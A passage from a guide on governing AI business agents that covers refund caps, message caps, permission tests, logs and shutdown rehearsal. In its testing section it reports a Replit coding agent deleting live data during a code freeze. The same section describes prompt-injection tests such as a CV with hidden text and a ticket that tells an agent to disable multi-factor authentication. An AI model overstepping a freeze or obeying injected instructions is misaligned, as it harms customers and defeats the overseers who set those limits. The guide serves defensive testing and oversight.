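The $600 total still applies to all automatic refunds combined. Dishonest customers could now get at most $3,000 through the support agent over 20 working days without a person noticing, down from $12,000. The restaurant owner with the cracked racks now has to wait for a clerk to approve her $180 refund, which is a reasonable trade-off if most refunds are small.

The gateway already closes a refund request once it has paid any part of it, but an attacker could file four requests for $45 each. The daily total would stop the fourth, but only after the company had paid $135. The gateway should therefore allow one automatic refund per order and send any further request to a clerk. It should also keep a request's original label when agents pass it back and forth. Otherwise, a customer's request could return from the billing agent looking like the company's own.

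### Agents that keep each other talking

Agents can waste money on each other without breaking any of these limits. Ratliff once joked to his agents about a company offsite. They took it as a plan and exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours. R&D World reports that they used up $30 of credit with the model provider before he shut them down.

A cap of ten messages an hour would have allowed 20 messages in those two hours, about 87% fewer. At the average cost of 20 cents a message, they would have cost $4 instead of $30. The actual cost would probably have been lower still, because a model usually processes the whole conversation again each time it replies, which makes later messages more expensive than early ones.

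The cap has to apply to the whole conversation. If each of Marlow & Pike's four agents could send ten messages an hour, they could exchange 80 in two hours. The software should also count messages over the previous 60 minutes instead of restarting the count on the hour. If it restarted on the hour, agents that began at 9:30 could together send 30 messages by 11:30, ten in each clock hour.

An hourly cap slows a pointless exchange but doesn't end it. Between six on Friday evening and eight on Monday morning, two agents could still send each other 620 messages, so Marlow & Pike also limits each refund request to six messages between agents. That is enough for the request, two questions and their answers, and a decision. If the agents haven't settled it by then, the software passes the request to the head of accounts.

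## Testing, monitoring and withdrawing an agent's access

Marlow & Pike's four agents now have 21 permissions between them and are also limited by a refund policy, a service that checks outgoing mail and a cap on messages between agents. Before the agents deal with real customers, a tester should try to break each limit twice, first without the model and then through it.

### Calling the forbidden actions directly

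In the first test, a script signs in with the agent's credentials and sends the forbidden calls. The model isn't involved, so the result depends only on the platform.

The support and billing agents have six permissions each, the recruiting agent five and the operations agent four. The test tries all 21 permitted calls, which should succeed. It also tries the other three agents' permissions from each agent's account, which adds 63 calls that should fail. No agent may delete mail, change a customer's email address or approve a purchase order, and trying those three actions from all four accounts adds 12 more calls that should fail, for a total of 96.

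A refusal doesn't always mean that the rule worked, so the tester should take four steps for each forbidden call:

1. **Make a permitted call first.** If the agent's token has expired, every call will fail and the forbidden ones will seem to pass the test.
2. **Aim the forbidden call at a harmless target**, such as a $1 payment from a test customer. If the rule is missing, the action will go through.
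3. **Read the reason for the refusal.** "Not permitted" is a pass. "Order not found" isn't, because the system may never have checked the permission.
4. **Look in the system itself** to confirm that nothing changed.

The tester should also try each route an agent could take to the same result. For the support agent, that means trying to send an email through Exchange, then submitting one to the sending service addressed to someone who never wrote in. For the billing agent, it means submitting a refund directly to the payment system as well as through the gateway.

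*IT Admin for the AI Workforce* (Aggarwal, 2026) describes a failure that this test could have caught. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted live data during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had access to the production database. A direct call aimed at a test record during the freeze would have safely revealed that access. Replit restored the data and now separates its development and production databases by default.

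### Asking the model to break the rules

In the second test, the tester writes to the agent as a customer, supplier or colleague would and tries to persuade it to do something forbidden.

| Role | Forbidden call sent directly | Persuasive request sent through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Refund $1 to a test customer | An email from "the finance director" demanding a refund before noon |
| Billing | Pay a test supplier | An attachment stating that the refund cap is now $2,000 |
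| Recruiting | Open a test invoice | A CV with hidden text asking for the other applications |
| Operations | Approve a test purchase order | A supplier's warning that the ovens will go to someone else tonight unless the agent approves the order |

Test requests should vary as much as real ones do. Uppala's four types are a good start: plain requests, implied requests, claims of authority, and requests that begin with a harmless step. Some should come late in a long session, after compaction has rewritten the earlier text.

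The tester should count an attempt at a forbidden action as a failure of the prompt, even if the platform blocks it. Aggarwal gives the example of a password-reset ticket with a hidden instruction to turn off multi-factor authentication for the whole organisation and email out the codes. In his design, software records a plan for the password reset before the model reads the ticket, then blocks any action outside that plan. If the model tries to turn off the authentication, the software will block it, but the test should still record a prompt failure.

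| Direct call | Model | What the company has learned |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Declines | Both limits worked in these tests |
| Refused | Attempts it | The platform works, but the prompt needs attention |
| Accepted | Declines | Only the prompt prevents the action |
| Accepted | Attempts it | Nothing prevents the action |

A company that tests only through the model can't distinguish the first row from the third. The second test is still necessary because an agent can cause harm without making a forbidden call. For example, the support agent might write "you won't have to pay for the broken ones", which only a test through the model would reveal.

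### What 200 clean trials prove

Suppose the support agent gets through 200 persuasive requests without a breach. If its true breach rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. Statisticians commonly take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 cases. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading: after 200 pages without a typo, up to 1.5% of pages could still contain one. Some researchers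 use a stricter convention, with 2.5% instead of 5%, which raises that limit to 1.8%.

At a rate of 1.5%, another 200 requests of the same kind would produce three breaches on average. The company would need about 3,000 trials without a breach to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

Those figures also hold only if the trials resemble what the agent will face. Two hundred variations on ten messages may provide little more evidence than ten trials, and an attacker can write something the tester never thought of.

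A refused direct call is strong evidence, but only about the call tested. If the gateway refuses a $201 refund because the cap is $200, it will refuse the same call again unless someone changes the rule, the role or the software, so repeating the test 200 times adds almost nothing. The refusal is no evidence about a refund in another currency or a call by another route.

The company should therefore rerun all 96 calls after every change to permissions or rules. Changes in Exchange can take up to two hours to take effect, so it should wait before testing them. It should repeat the model trials when it changes the prompt, the agent's model or the model that writes the summaries. To test rules that depend on earlier calls, such as the daily refund total, it should send a series of calls, including two at the same moment.

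### What a log entry has to hold

For each action, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, who requested the action, what the agent did, which resource it acted on, which rule the software applied, and what the result was. Aggarwal, a co-founder of the agent software company Decawork, proposes a similar record that also links the action to its approved plan. He keeps the requester separate from the support ticket because a ticket can record why someone gave the agent authority but isn't a person or an account.

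Marlow & Pike adds to each entry the time and a number that stays with the request as it passes between agents. The gateway writes the entries, so they don't depend on an agent's description of its own work. The four entries in the table help when the restaurant owner rings to complain that she has received $45 for her cracked racks instead of $180. The table leaves out the request number and the order because they are the same in all four entries.

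| Time | Agent | Requester | Action | Rule applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | Support | Restaurant owner, by email | File a request for $180 | Support may file refund requests | Allowed |
| 09:15 | Billing | Restaurant owner, by email | Refund $180 | $50 cap on requests from customers' email | Held for a clerk |
| 09:16 | Billing | Restaurant owner, by email | Refund $45 | Below the cap, with an open request | Allowed |
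| 10:05 | Billing | Restaurant owner, by email | Refund $180, approved by a clerk | No refund on a closed request | Refused |

This is enough for the head of accounts to work out most of what happened. The gateway held the $180 refund correctly. A minute later the billing agent tried a smaller amount, and the gateway paid it because the request was still open. That payment closed the request, so the clerk's approval came too late.

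If the log held only completed actions, she would see a request for $180 and a refund of $45, but not the held refund between them or the clerk's late approval. The rule column shows why the gateway allowed the payment, so she can see that the gateway should freeze a request while a clerk is considering it. She then searches for other held refunds followed by smaller ones, and pays the owner the missing $135.

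The log doesn't record why the agent tried $45. She has to read the owner's email and the model's session to find out whether the customer suggested a part payment or the model came up with it. The company should keep the email and the session for as long as it keeps the log, and only the people who investigate should have access to them.

### Signs of trouble

Repeated refused calls are the easiest warning sign to count. Ten in an hour might mean that someone is attacking the agent, or that the agent lacks a permission it needs for legitimate work. An administrator can usually tell which from the log entries, because an attack tends to involve one requester asking for several unrelated actions.

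Entra's monitoring service for agents, ID Protection, detects six types of risk, according to Microsoft. These include failed access attempts, sudden increases in sign-ins, and access to resources the agent doesn't normally use. Microsoft suggests that a sign-in spike may mean someone is reusing a stolen token. The detections are "offline", so they come after the event, and they don't block an agent unless an administrator has written a separate policy that blocks high-risk agents. Entra doesn't record refusals at Marlow & Pike's own gateway, so the company has to count those itself.

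Another sign is an unused permission. If the billing agent hasn't marked an invoice as disputed for 90 days, there may have been no disputes, or the clerks may be marking disputes by hand. In the second case, the agent doesn't need the permission, but an attacker could still use it.

An organisation should also check regularly for new files that people have shared with an agent's user account. Marlow & Pike's agents don't have such accounts, so the company looks for attachments that staff have forwarded to the agents' mailboxes. If it finds a spreadsheet of customers' debts in the support mailbox, it should remove the file and give the clerk who sent it another way to get help.

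A sponsor's departure is easy to miss because Entra automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor. Microsoft warns that nobody is alerted unless the company has set up a workflow to do so, and that the agent keeps all its permissions. At Marlow & Pike, the head of accounts sponsors the billing agent, and the finance director approves extensions of its access. If the finance director is also her manager, the finance director would inherit the sponsorship when she left and could both request and approve the next extension.

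Rising approval rates are harder to interpret. If the reviewer used to approve 85% of the support agent's drafts and now approves 99%, the drafts may have improved, or the reviewer may have stopped reading them. The company can check by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts, which the sending service blocks even if someone approves them. If the reviewer catches all ten planted errors, the same calculation as before shows that the result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26%.

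The label on a draft may also affect how well people check it. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group. They gave 1,200 managers identical documents and attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 or a human. At companies that already listed agents on their organisation charts, managers caught 16% fewer errors in documents attributed to the AI employee than in those attributed to the AI tool. That result covers only some of the managers, so it needs repeating, but it is easy to head the approval screen "Draft produced by software" and leave out any human name.

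### Review dates and expiry dates

The billing agent's access expires after 90 days. Marlow & Pike schedules the review two weeks earlier, on day 76, so that nobody has to rush the renewal to keep invoices going out. At the review, the sponsor compares the agent's permissions with the log and asks whether the agent has used each one, whether a current task still needs it, and whether anyone would notice if it were removed.

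If the answer to all three is no, the company removes the permission and reruns the direct calls, now expecting a refusal. A rarely used permission may still be worth keeping if its task happens once a year, but the company can instead grant it only for the week of the task.

An agent can keep its access for days after a reviewer denies it. According to Daily.Entra.News' *Agent Default Inactivity Policy*, part of a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a reviewer in Entra can now deny a whole access package. Entra withdraws the package and everything granted through it on the review's end date. If the reviewer denies a dangerous package on the first day of a two-week review, the agent could keep it for another 13 days. An administrator should manually remove any access that can't wait until the end date.

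An expiry date ends an agent's access even if nobody carries out the review. Microsoft Entra notifies the sponsor as the date approaches, and the access package lapses if the sponsor does nothing. Companies can also set a period after which an inactive agent loses its access.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

If the billing agent starts paying the wrong people on a Friday afternoon, someone has to stop it without first working out how. The company should write the procedure down and practise it with the real agent at a quiet time:

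1. **Refuse the agent at the gateway.** This takes effect at once for every tool behind it.
2. **Disable the agent's identity in Entra.** It then can't get new tokens.
3. **Revoke or replace existing credentials**, including any key that the accounts software issued to the agent.
4. **Stop scheduled jobs and clear the queues.** This covers the nightly reminders, drafts waiting to go out and refunds waiting for approval.
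5. **Redirect the mailbox** to a named person, with an automatic reply that gives a phone number.
6. **Make a call that the agent is normally allowed to make.** It should now fail.

Withdrawal starts at the gateway because disabling an identity may not cancel tokens that Entra has already issued. If the agent has a user account, an administrator should also revoke its refresh tokens, which let software get new access tokens without signing in again. Daily.Entra.News' *Users Revoke Access* (2026) describes this procedure for staff accounts, so the rehearsal should confirm that it also works for an agent's account.

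Queued work is easy to overlook when withdrawing an agent's access. Marlow & Pike's sending service has its own account, so it could keep sending the billing agent's approved drafts after the agent has stopped. Scheduled jobs could also start again later if someone re-enables the agent's identity in Entra, because that restores its access.

Microsoft lets an administrator disable one agent, every agent made from a blueprint, or all the agents in the organisation. Because Marlow & Pike has a separate blueprint for each role, it can shut down billing without affecting support. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* divides the widest option into three policies. The first blocks agent identities, the second blocks agents' user accounts, and the third stops staff from signing in to agents or having agents act for them. A company that turns on only the first could leave some agents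 running.

Microsoft recommends trying these policies in report-only mode, which records what they would have blocked. This helps identify what else would break, but it doesn't block anything, so the rehearsal also has to include real enforcement. Microsoft also warns that blocking all agent identities may lead teams to run agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to spot.

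During an investigation, the company should disable the agent instead of deleting it, to keep its identity and details. If someone has stolen a credential, the company has to replace it before re-enabling the agent. When the agent's job ends permanently, the company should delete it. Microsoft describes this as a "soft delete" with automatic cleanup of related records. Deleting the agent doesn't deal with an ordinary mailbox that it read as an application, so someone must decide separately who keeps the mail.

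The company should time the rehearsal in minutes. If the first five steps take 40 minutes because only the IT manager knows where the accounts software's keys are stored, the company can fix that before a real incident.

### How many organisations do this

The closest independent figure for how many organisations rehearse a shutdown comes from a survey by ISACA, a professional body for people who work in IT audit, security and governance. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Another 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) describes the sample.

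In an ISACA survey, 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, but that figure doesn't come from timed rehearsals. ISACA sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from a worrying result, though less directly than a company that sells access controls. The questions also covered AI systems in general, and a firm might be able to switch off a chatbot without knowing how to withdraw an agent's permissions.

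The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reports that 24% of businesses that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it had practices for managing its cyber risks. Some of those businesses had no AI to manage yet, which probably lowers the figure. The survey, for which Ipsos did the fieldwork between August and December 2025, also found that 25% of all businesses and 57% of medium-sized ones had formal incident response plans, so many companies would have to write a general plan before adding agents to it.

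Most surveys that ask specifically about agents come from vendors. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that 21% had a formal process for retiring agents and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells agent security software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

That month, the same industry body surveyed 228 professionals with funding from Aembit, another seller of access controls. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports that 49% would cut off an agent's access by disabling its identity and 49% by revoking its session tokens, while 7% had no clear way to cut it off. Only 29% were very confident that they could withdraw access quickly, and a third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. *Global CISO Insights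 2026*, from Okta, which sells identity software, reports that an average of 26% could revoke an agent's access in minutes.

ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* reports a survey by JumpCloud, which sells access management and whose co-founder wrote the article. Of the 800 IT leaders surveyed in the UK and US, 21% had controls for governing "non-human identities", a category that includes ordinary software accounts as well as agents. The share requiring human review before high-risk AI actions had fallen from 40% to a quarter in six months. Baron found that 53% of organisations had human approval or review steps for sensitive actions. Some of that gap may reflect a real change over the year, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

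The Token Security survey found that 65% of organisations had suffered an incident involving an agent in the past year, while another Cloud Security Alliance survey found 47%. All of these surveys rely on what respondents said about their own organisations, and none checked whether a shutdown worked. ISACA's 12% is therefore the best available estimate for regular testing, and the share that has rehearsed withdrawing an agent's access could well be lower.
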